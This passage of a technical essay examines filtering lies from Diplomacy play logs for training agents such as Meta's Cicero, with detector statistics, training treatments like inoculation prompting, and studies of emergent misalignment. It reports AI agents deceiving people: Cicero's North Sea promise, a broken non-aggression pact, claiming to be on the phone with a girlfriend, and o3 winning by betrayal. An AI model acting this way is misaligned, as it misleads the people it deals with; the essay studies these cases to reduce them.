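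People also make false accusations. A player who loses a territory may call the attacker a liar when there was no promise or the two had misunderstood each other. Some accusations are tactics meant to extract a concession. The scoring model learns from all of these, so it will give some honest turns high scores, probably those with surprising attacks. Removing those turns makes attacks rarer in the remaining data than in real play, so an intent model trained on it may underestimate how often people attack.

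These faults are fairly harmless for Meta's purpose, because the intent model may still label a missed lie with the promised move. They would be much more serious for a developer who used the lie score to delete lies from an imitator's training data. Every missed lie would stay in the data for the imitator to copy, and these would disproportionately be lies that had completely fooled their victims.

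A developer with a Diplomacy dialogue model could measure how serious this is by calculating the lie score for each turn of Peskov and colleagues' games and comparing it with the senders' labels, separately for lies the recipient suspected and lies the recipient believed. Bakhtin and colleagues mention that dataset in their review of earlier work but report no such test.

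## Choosing a threshold and treating the flagged examples

Meta removed the most suspicious 5% of turns but did not report how many lies remained. A developer who has tested a detector on labeled messages can estimate that number, then decide how strict to be and what to do with the flagged messages.

### How many lies remain

Take a log of N messages with base rate b, and a detector with recall r and false positive rate f. The log contains bN lies, and the detector misses b(1 − r)N of them. It correctly passes (1 − b)(1 − f)N truthful messages. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the residual lie share is

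s = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The table applies this to 10,000 messages, of which 500 are lies. It uses the error rates that *Should I Trust You?* reports for CTRL-D and for Llama's direct verdicts.

| | CTRL-D | Llama, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.238 | 0.551 |
| False positive rate | 1/920 (0.1%) | 412/920 (44.8%) |
| Lies left, of 500 | 381 | 225 |
| Truthful messages left, of 9,500 | 9,490 | 5,246 |
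| Residual lie share | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Llama removes more than twice as many lies as CTRL-D, but lies make up a slightly larger share of the messages that remain, because Llama also removes nearly half of the honest messages. CTRL-D removes about ten honest messages.

Neither filter changes the data much, and the formula shows why when written in odds:

s / (1 − s) = [b / (1 − b)] · [(1 − r) / (1 − f)].

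The last factor is 0.76 for CTRL-D and 0.81 for Llama, and it would be 1 for a detector that flags messages at random. Lowering the share of lies from 5% to 1% requires a factor of 0.19, which means a recall of at least 81% even with no false alarms. None of the Diplomacy detectors tested against senders' labels comes close.

The published precision figures can't be used directly in such a calculation, because precision depends on the base rate. In the test sample, where 8% of messages were lies, Llama flagged about nine truthful messages for every lie it caught. At 5%, with fewer lies to catch and more truthful messages to flag by mistake, it would flag about 15 for every lie it caught, and its precision would fall from 9.5% to about 6%. This assumes that lies in the log are as easy to detect as those in the test sample, which CTRL-D's results on Meta's data give some reason to doubt.

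### Setting the threshold

Most detectors score each message, and the developer chooses the score above which a message is flagged. Removing another batch of messages lowers the residual lie share whenever that batch contains a larger share of lies than the rest of the data. With a detector that ranks messages even slightly better than chance, this is true at almost any threshold, so a developer who considered only the residual lie share would keep deleting messages. The developer therefore has to set the limit by the value of the honest messages that would be lost.

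Suppose a developer is willing to lose up to k honest messages to remove one lie. Deleting a message is then worthwhile if the probability that it is a lie exceeds 1/(k + 1). With k = 9, the developer should delete any message that is more than 10% likely to be a lie. This probability has to reflect the share of lies in the log being filtered. If a detector was calibrated on data with 8% lies and the log has 5%, the developer should multiply the detector's odds by about 0.6, which lowers a score of 50% to 38%.

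Developers of large language models face the same trade-off when they filter harmful web text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes repeatedly adjusting the thresholds, using 600,000 samples scored for safety, to avoid losing informative documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out hazardous knowledge about biology, used two stages for part of its data. A list of blocked terms alone removed 9.36% of the documents, but having a classifier review the documents it caught reduced that to 4.96%.

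A similar arrangement could restore honest messages that a crude lie detector has flagged, which would improve precision, but its recall could not exceed the detector's. Suppose Llama screened a log with 5% lies and a perfect judge then reviewed everything it flagged. The judge would restore all the honest messages, but 2.3% of the remaining data would still be lies because the judge would not review the ones Llama missed.

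### What the average hides

Agents and people lie more often in some situations than in others. In the invented example in which Germany asks England for support, England wrote eight false promises and two refusals before attacking, so the base rate of lies is 80%. If the two detectors worked as well there as elsewhere, lies would make up 75% of the messages left after filtering with CTRL-D and 76% with Llama.

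An agent that receives its planned moves as an input can therefore still learn to make a false promise before three out of four attacks, even when lies make up only 4% of the whole filtered log. To bring that share below 10% of attacks, the filter would need a recall of 97%. Developers should estimate the base rate and the recall separately for messages sent before attacks, even though this means labeling many more of those messages.

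The missed lies probably also differ from the ones the filter removes. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have compared an agent's lies before and after filtering. In the test sample for CTRL-D, 41 of the 80 lies were missed by the detector and had no proposal that the parser could extract. None of those 41 was categorized as a deceptive move. If every lie the detector caught had an extractable proposal, lies without one made up 51% of all the lies and 67% of the missed ones.

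An agent trained on the remaining examples would see relatively few false offers of support and relatively many vague assurances of friendship. It might then learn to lie in ways the same detector can't find. Fewer flags on the agent's own messages would be poor evidence of honesty, because the filter kept only training examples that the detector didn't flag.

### Does a small remainder matter?

A model that only imitates Diplomacy players should lie roughly as often as the players in its training data did in similar situations. Bad examples can affect general-purpose language models more strongly. Fine-tuning such a model (training it further) on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

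Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested how the share of bad training data affects honesty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary instruction data mixed with 1% to 50% wrong medical advice. One of their tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. With 1% bad data, Qwen's honesty score on one part of MASK was 25% below the original model's and more than 30% below that of a Qwen model fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone. Llama's score fell by only 8%.

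The other test, DeceptionBench, measures how often the model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers for each share that Hu and colleagues report.

| Share of bad data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | not reported | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | not reported |
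| 50% | 26.7 | not reported |

Qwen's rate rises with the dose, but Llama's shows no clear pattern and is lower at 50% than at 30%. The percentages fit a test of about 180 scenarios, so Qwen's increase at 2% would be from 34 deceptive answers to 41. Chance could easily produce that difference. The MASK result is better evidence that a small dose matters, at least for Qwen. Neither model got consistently worse at tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the change.

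Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on conversations between the model and simulated therapy clients, keeping the ones the clients rated most highly. Some clients had biased or unhealthy views. The rate of deceptive answers was 27.9% when no clients were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, and 36.5% when all were. This setup is closer to learning from play because the data are conversations, but language models played the clients.

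*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise concludes that bad samples can cause substantial dishonesty when they make up only 1% to 5% of the data, and that reducing their share reduces the severity. Hu co-wrote an earlier edition, so this is not independent confirmation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a larger model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, but that experiment did not vary the share of bad samples.

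Diluting bad data can also hide the damage. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of helpful, honest chat and code containing security holes. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and some misalignment appeared with just 5% insecure code.

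A language model trained on filtered Diplomacy logs might similarly behave well in ordinary chat and lie when a conversation resembles a negotiation, so tests should use prompts that resemble the game. None of these studies varies the share of lies in human play, so they don't show whether 4% is acceptable or whether reaching 1% would be worth the effort. Peskov and colleagues' 842 labeled lies would be enough for a small experiment that trains models on the same games with different shares of lies.

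*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe images after training on data in which the filter found none, and that later fine-tuning on only safe data made unsafe images more frequent. Generating images is a distant analogy for making promises, but the result is a reason to judge the filter by how the agent behaves after training on the filtered data.

### Deleting flagged messages

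Deletion is the simplest treatment, and the best early comparison with its alternatives is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small language models from scratch to avoid toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. (The evidence on treatments from here on comes from general language models, except for Cicero's relabelling. None of it measures lies in play logs.)

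Filtering was the best or second-best method at preventing the unwanted output, but on personal information and code it caused the largest loss of general ability. The researchers measured that loss by how far the model's predictions diverged from those of a much stronger model. Part of it may come from the filter discarding whole documents with a bad average score, while the other methods acted on single sentences or lines of code.

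CTRL-D flags only about 1% of a log, so deleting what it flags should do little harm to an agent's ability. The risk is greater when the detector is crude or the developer deletes whole conversations. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that language models trained only on the highest-quality tier of their data eventually performed worse than models that also saw lower tiers marked with their quality, apparently because the first group exhausted the good data and began to overfit. That experiment measured performance, however, and the paper notes that filtering does work for suppressing an unwanted ability.

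Deleting a deceptive message from a conversation also removes the context for the replies to it. If we delete England's false promise but keep Germany's reply of "great, thanks for the support", the model learns to thank people for offers they never made.

### Keeping lies as input

A developer can avoid this by leaving the lie in the conversation while not training the model to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, developed this method for toxic text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If lᵢ is 1 for a token in a flagged passage and 0 otherwise, the training loss is

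L = −Σᵢ (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The flagged tokens add nothing to the loss, but they stay in the context the model uses to predict later tokens. To predict Germany's reply, or its complaint after the attack, the model has to use England's lie.

Wang and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter language model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from toxic Reddit threads. Their method made the model better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones without making its own output more toxic. The model also recognized toxic comments better than one trained in the ordinary way on the same toxic text. It needed to see the toxic sentences, since training on only the harmless sentences from those threads did not improve recognition.

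They also tried a harsher version that penalizes the model for giving flagged tokens a high probability. It made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the milder version. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty worked well for toxicity but barely helped with personal information or code. The harsher version is riskier when the detector is imperfect, because it trains the model away from every honest message that the detector flags. With Llama's flags, about 94% of the penalized messages would be honest.

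For chat logs, the milder version seems better than deletion in nearly every respect. It removes the same lies from what the model learns to write, and the replies still make sense. Lies that the filter misses remain, so they make up the same 3.9% or 4.1% of the messages the model imitates as with deletion. The model also learns to respond to lies as people did, and the recipients in Peskov and colleagues' games believed four out of five lies. A developer who wants a sceptical agent would need to add something, such as training the agent to predict the sender's orders.

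### Marking examples as honest or dishonest

A developer can also keep the lies in the training data and label them. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learns separate distributions, p(y | x, good) and p(y | x, bad), and the developer supplies the "good" marker whenever the model generates text.

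Training with markers cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model still understood text about as well as one trained the ordinary way, though filtering did better on a test of writing working code. Markers worked better when used throughout training than when added only near the end. This may matter for a strategic agent built on an existing language model, because its developer can add markers only at the end.

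Markers don't compensate for a weak detector. If the developer marks every unflagged message as honest, the model learns its "honest" setting from the same messages that deletion would have kept, including the missed lies. Markers do preserve the information in the flagged messages, which is most useful when many of them are honest. They also leave the model able to lie on request. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour, and it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds, whichever training method they had used.

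Markers could carry more detail than "good" and "bad". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attaches labels that describe how each example was evaluated, in the hope that the model will generalize to stricter evaluation than was used in training. A Diplomacy developer could mark some messages as checked by the sender and others as checked only against the orders. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

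### Asking for the lie during training

Inoculation prompting uses a marker whose meaning the model already understands. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to deceive the other player. The developer removes this request when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because the request makes the behaviour unsurprising. The loss −log p(y | x) is already low when x asks for y, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour.

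One of their experiments resembles training on a log with flagged lies. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, half in Spanish and half in French. When none of the examples carried an instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the French ones carried none, it reliably answered in French. However, the researchers knew which examples were in Spanish, and lies are harder to identify.

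The prompt's wording affects how well it works. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on conversations that taught it to agree with users' answers to math problems. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this habit much more than telling it to "respond" as if it was. They suggest choosing a prompt that strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Adding such prompts to clean data didn't significantly reduce task performance, although in one setting the model became worse at following instructions. The performance result is reassuring for a developer whose detector flags many honest messages.

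The main failure is that related prompts can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the training prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 21.6% of unrelated questions after learning from another model's answers, and to 11.6% after learning from its own. In another experiment, a model trained to adopt a sinister persona sometimes returned to it even when given an instruction that meant the opposite of the training prompt.

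This result is worrying for play logs because the human messages in them were written by someone other than the agent, and they lack the private reasoning that reduced the problem when Dubiński and colleagues included it. If a developer trains an agent on lies under the instruction "lie to the other players", later telling it never to lie to the other players might trigger the lies.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this problem by requesting the bad behaviour only in the prompts for examples that might contain it. They paired a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbade the behaviour, and repeated those examples often. The prompts for all the other examples requested the behaviour. In a test with dangerous medical advice, 59.9% of a model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful after ordinary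 training, 29.3% when every prompt requested the behaviour, and 10.6% with the new method. The figure was 11.7% after training only on clean advice.

Bad examples left in the clean set made the unwanted behaviour much more common under ordinary prompts, while clean examples that wrongly carried the request did little harm. A developer using this method should therefore treat a message as doubtful unless it is clearly honest. The researchers introduced both kinds of error at random, whereas a lie detector misses particular kinds of lies.

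For Diplomacy, the clean set could contain messages whose promises matched the sender's orders and didn't contradict what the sender told anyone else. The set has to include negotiation, not just small talk. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues wanted a model to learn French without the capital letters that came with it, clean examples in ordinary French preserved 69% of the French, compared with 2% for clean examples with neither trait.

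Some later variants restrict who can ask for the bad behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the request, so developers can strip the password from users' messages before the model receives them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a newly learned word as the label, which ordinary instructions are presumably less likely to resemble.

### Changing the message or its label

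The remaining treatments turn a lie into an honest example. Cicero's relabelling keeps the message and changes the intent attached to it. This works only if a planner supplies the agent's real plan during play.

Rewriting keeps the real plan and changes the message. If England promised support and then attacked, a language model could replace the promise with a refusal or a noncommittal answer. Rewriting is attractive because, unlike deletion or relabelling, it would supply examples of honest messages sent before attacks, which human logs lack.

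The closest test of rewriting comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments. In their six settings, 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and the researchers also had a clean version of every example. Training on all the clean versions is equivalent to a flawless rewrite. In the table, a score of 1 for the wanted trait is the level in the model trained on all the clean versions. For the unwanted trait, 0 is the level before fine-tuning and 1 is the level after training on the mixed examples without treatment.

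| Treatment | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait, standard prompt | Unwanted trait, range of ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the mixed examples | 0.560 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Delete them and repeat the rest about 20 times | 0.910 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Replace them with clean versions | 1.000 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Request the unwanted trait in all but the clean examples | 0.970 | 0.045 | 0.115 |

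Replacing the flagged examples worked best overall. Repeating the few clean examples looks nearly as good, but in the setting with harmful financial advice it left a model that failed a basic quality check on 287 of 600 answers. Deletion would do better in Diplomacy, where about 95% of messages are already honest.

A real rewriter would make mistakes, because it has to infer the sender's plans from the orders in the log. It could turn a promise that the sender meant but later broke into a refusal. The rest of the conversation would also stop making sense, because Germany's thanks and moves were responses to the original promise. Ending the training example at the rewritten message would be safer. Even then, the agent would learn to decline requests the way a language model does, which may sound odd to Diplomacy players.

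### Which treatment to use

A developer could combine these treatments, for example by keeping most flagged lies as input only and rewriting the few hundred that came just before an attack. The table gives a starting point for common cases, though its choices are based largely on experiments with other kinds of text.

| Situation | Treatment | Where to set the threshold | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
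| The agent learns to write from whole conversations | Keep flagged messages as input, but don't train the agent to write them | Low enough to catch most lies, if honest data are plentiful | The agent still imitates the lies that the detector missed |
| Examples stand alone and honest ones are plentiful | Delete | Low, but check which situations become rare | The agent loses practice in tense negotiations |
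| A planner can supply the agent's real moves | Relabel with the moves that the message describes | Strict enough to keep false promises out of the labeling model's data | Wrong labels on promises made before attacks |
| The detector is uncertain about most messages | Mark the doubtful ones with a request for deception, and repeat the clearly honest ones under varied prompts | Very strict about which messages count as honest | A similar prompt brings the lies back |
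| The log has few honest messages before attacks | Rewrite confirmed lies and end the example there | High, using the orders as evidence | Invented plans and unnatural refusals |
| The model only predicts what other players will do | Keep the lies as input, along with the orders that followed | No filter needed | Removing lies would make the model too trusting |

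## Testing the trained agent for playing strength and honesty

A low residual lie share suggests that an agent will be honest but doesn't prove it. A developer has to test the agent in play to find out whether it is honest and whether filtering has made it a weaker player.

### What a fair test needs

The test should compare two agents that differ only in whether the filter was used. For Cicero, this would mean training a second intent model on all the turns, including the most suspicious 5%, then relabeling every message with that model and retraining the dialogue model. The planner and the checks on outgoing messages would stay the same. Both agents would play against people, because copies of an agent may not react to lies as people do.

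The developer should measure playing strength, lies told, lies believed and trust received separately. The agent's average score measures its strength. To count lies told, the developer can log the agent's planned moves each time it sends a message and check whether the message contradicts them. Human players' plans can't be logged this way. To count lies believed, the developer can have recipients mark which messages they believe. Trust can be measured by how often other players support the agent's moves or follow its suggestions. These measures can diverge, since an honest agent that writes clumsily may get little trust, and a strong planner may win without being trusted.

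Differences in strength take many games to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two agents' true averages differ by δ, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires about

n = 15.7 · (σ / δ)²

games per agent. Diplomacy scores vary widely, and Meta's simulated games imply a σ of roughly 18 to 32 percentage points. With a σ of 25, detecting a five-point difference would take about 390 games per agent. Against six people at a time, in fast games of under two hours, that is more than 8,000 hours of human play.

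Honesty takes fewer games to measure than playing strength because each game contains many messages. If one agent contradicts its plan in 1% of messages and the other in 2%, 40 games each at 130 messages a game would give about 52 and 104 contradictions. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even if the contradictions cluster somewhat.

The developer also has to decide whether to tell the players about the agent. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents until afterwards. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Secrecy keeps such attacks from biasing the results, but it requires the agent to pass as a person, which is awkward in a test of honesty.

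### Cicero's league results

Meta's team didn't run this comparison, but its results show how well an agent built with a lie filter can play. Cicero's average score over 40 league games was 25.8%. Seven players share each game's points, so an average player would score 14.3%. The opponents' average of 12.4% is just the remaining points divided by six, so it isn't separate evidence.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, placing fourth of 46 in the table of scores that Brown and colleagues published. One person averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league.

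The supplement also reports how often one player supported a move that another player then made. Cicero took part in 2.6 such coordinated moves per game, compared with 3.5 for the people in the same games. The figure fell to 2.1 when the team had Cicero choose its orders before any conversation, so talking did help Cicero coordinate.

Brown and colleagues also tested altered versions of Cicero in simulated games. Each version played 280 games against six copies of either Cicero or an agent that imitated human play.

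| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitators | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| No filters against nonsense | 35.8% | not reported |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Estimates positions from human games only, without RL | 25.8% | 8.2% |
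| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

None of these versions removes only the lie filter. But the filter affects Cicero's messages only through the intent labels, so a version without intents also loses whatever the filter contributed. That version did as well as the full agent against six Ciceros, give or take about two percentage points. Removing the position values learned through RL hurt performance much more.

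Honesty may still affect an agent's playing strength against people. The imitators responded mainly to the number of messages, and extra messages made almost no difference against other Ciceros, so neither group was a good test of whether an agent loses allies by lying.

### Playing against people who knew about the bot

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* comes closer to measuring all four things, although it has no unfiltered agent for comparison. Its 24 games had two to four human players each, 69 in total, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99 seats. A game typically lasted 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. Players knew that at least one opponent was a computer but had to guess which.

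Cicero won 20 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Chance alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people playing the same country. As Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Suspected as lies | Successful attempts at persuasion |
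|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | not applicable | 8.6% |
| A person to a person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | not applicable | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, and the true gap is probably larger than the table shows. In the researchers' validation sample, the detector found 20 of 28 broken commitments and wrongly flagged 19 of 4,764 other messages. Correcting for these errors with the base-rate formula for annotators gives rates of about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. The correction assumes that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of messages, and its detection rate is based on only 28 broken commitments. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per seat, so the difference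 per game is smaller than the difference per message.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero's messages of being lies twice as often as human players' messages. In the survey after the games, 45% of 42 responses agreed that human players had communicated transparently, while 17% agreed that the AI players had. Keeping its promises was evidently not enough for Cicero to earn players' trust. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what Cicero says during a game is "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

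May's description seems to conflict with the low rate of broken commitments, but the detector checks only specific moves. Cicero's intents also cover only moves, so no similar mechanism keeps its statements about friendship, motives or past events truthful.

Persuasion is the study's best measure of how much a player was trusted. Players entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and an attempt to persuade counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in their plan. Cicero and the human players each made such attempts in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Prejudice against the bot may explain part of this gap. Players' guesses about who was a computer already had an average F1 score of 0.58 at the end of the first turn, which rose to 0.81 by the end of the game.

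The players also lied more to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. The paper divides both numbers by all 7,395 messages the players sent, giving 3.7% and 0.6%, but dividing by the messages sent to each group gives about 5.3% and 2.0%. An honest agent may therefore receive more lies than a person would, at least if its opponents can recognize it.

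The researchers also ran 180 games among Ciceros to see how much communication mattered. In each game, four copies were silent and three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Sending only messages about moves worked best, but it added 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

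An agent with Cicero's honesty measures can beat good human players, but most of its strength comes from its planner. If replacing its messages with random ones hardly affects its results against copies of itself, those games can't be used to measure how much a better or worse lie filter would reduce playing strength. An agent that depends on negotiation to win could lose more strength from the filter, or gain more from being honest.

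The developers' belief that Cicero played better when honest has a similar limit, since a better strategist might gain from some lies. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* (2022) quotes Adam Lerer, a member of the team, who said one reason for abandoning deception was that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". An agent with that weakness is better off telling no lies, because it can't tell which ones will lose it an ally.

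### Did Cicero deceive people?

The strongest evidence that Cicero deceived other players comes from its games. The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which the journal *Patterns* published in 2024, examined Cicero's transcripts and found several cases of deception. In the best known, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

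In the same game, Cicero agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.

Mike Lewis, another member of Meta's team, had written that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its current plans, though it sometimes "changes its mind". A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia, but *AI Deception* argues that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the invasion with Germany when it made its promise to England.

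The order of the messages doesn't quite settle this, because Cicero's plan can change with every message. It could have switched from invading to defending and back again, which is most plausible when two plans have almost equal value. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay, accepts that this reading is technically possible but calls it absurd. It argues that whether Cicero's words and actions misled another player matters more than what happened inside the program.

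There are at least two other possible explanations. The promise was conditional and an intent is only a list of moves, so perhaps no planned move could contradict it. The dialogue model could also have ignored its intent. The team's test of the outgoing-message check suggests that a little under 1% of the messages Cicero sent, or about one per game, contradicted its plan. The planned moves Cicero stored for each message would show which explanation is right, but the transcripts alone don't.

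The North Sea promise may or may not have been a lie under a definition based on the sender's belief. The answer is clearer under the other definitions. Cicero encouraged England to rely on its protection without mentioning an attack it was discussing with Germany, which made England's beliefs less accurate. If Cicero then failed to defend England, it also broke a commitment. The attack on Russia broke a commitment regardless of what Cicero had planned when it made the agreement.

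Lewis's statement and *AI Deception* can both be right, because the first describes how Meta designed the messages and the second describes what happened to the people who received them. Gwern, a writer quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, makes the general point that honesty is "a system-level property", so a program built from honest parts can still deceive. Noam Brown accepted part of this at the time, saying in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the team filtered out the most extreme deception but that the bot "will strategically leave out information".

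However, a few transcripts don't show how often Cicero deceived people. *AI Deception* calls it "an expert liar", which is hard to reconcile with the 24-game study. In that study, Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did and persuaded them less often. The survey defines deception as systematic, and selected examples are weak evidence of a systematic pattern.

A better lie filter would not have prevented most of these cases, because filtering doesn't stop the planner from changing its plan after making a promise. A developer could have the agent send a correction whenever its plan no longer matches a promise, but this would warn the target of a surprise attack.

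*AI Deception* also describes a false claim that filtering out lies would not prevent. Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A person who wrote this in a training game was probably telling the truth, so even a perfect lie filter would keep the message. It becomes false only when a program repeats it. To prevent such claims, a developer would need to remove or rewrite true statements about players' lives, or check the agent's messages for claims that it is human.

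### Do honest language models lose?

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without training on human games, so researchers can compare models that differ in how honest they tend to be. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each tested model play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. For four of the tested models, they used GPT-4o to extract promises from eight games per model and compare them with the orders that followed.

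The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These figures are not directly comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. Many of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the promises that the models broke most often included offers of support, which are hard to carry out correctly. The GPT-4o judge's results can also differ between runs, and a reliability check on 50 messages found a kappa of 0.5.

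Breaking promises brought no obvious advantage. Kimi K2 had an average game score of 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. (The score combines how long a player survives, how many centres it holds, and how early it wins.)

The makers' own accounts give a different impression. Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* reports that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and betraying other players, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* reports that Claude models kept collaborating when survival required deception. An honest model that won't attack a neighbour at the right moment will lose games through excessive loyalty, since a player can attack without being dishonest if it hasn't promised not to.

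It is also unclear whether o3 won because it lied. When Duffy and colleagues removed all communication, o3 beat Kimi K2's average by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when the models could talk. If anything, talking narrowed o3's lead, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. That would mean keeping agreements weakens an agent's play, but 20 games per model are too few to be confident that the two leads differ.

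These models date from mid-2025 and differ in much more than honesty. A fairer test would use one model with two versions of its training data or instructions and penalize broken promises separately from invalid orders.

### Is an honest agent easy to fool?

An agent trained only on kept promises might treat every promise it receives as reliable. This risk is mainly in the model that predicts other players' moves, not the dialogue model.

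The invented example in which France asks England to leave the Channel shows when this matters. England gains 0.04 by trusting an honest France and loses 0.06 by trusting a treacherous one (0.17 − 0.11). If p is the probability that France keeps its word, England should accept when

0.04p > 0.06(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 60%. Suppose people keep such promises 90% of the time. A model trained on the full log predicts 90%, a model trained without the lies predicts nearly 100%, and both sensibly accept. But if people keep their word only half the time when the Channel is empty, the first model declines and the second still accepts, at an average cost of 0.01. Filtering therefore does the most harm in situations where betrayal is common.

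Leaving lies in the data doesn't stop false messages from misleading a model, however. Brown and colleagues measured this weakness, which could lead the imitator to lose Paris. In one position the model, playing England, gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, though England had never agreed, the model gave Belgium 85%. The lies in its data were apparently too few or too different from this one to prevent the change.

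Cicero protects itself from lies by planning, without trying to judge whether a message is a lie. Its planning accounts for what the other player would gain by breaking a promise and how badly Cicero's own moves would then turn out. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England offers to leave the English Channel if Cicero, playing France, moves two armies away from the coast. Cicero withdraws a fleet, as it would for a sincere peace offer, but keeps the armies in place because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

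Cicero seems to resist deception by people. Human players lied to it more often than to each other, but their attempts to change its moves succeeded only 8.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% against other people. The measure doesn't separate honest persuasion from trickery, so Cicero may simply be hard to persuade. It may have rejected good offers along with bad ones, which would fit its lower number of coordinated moves.

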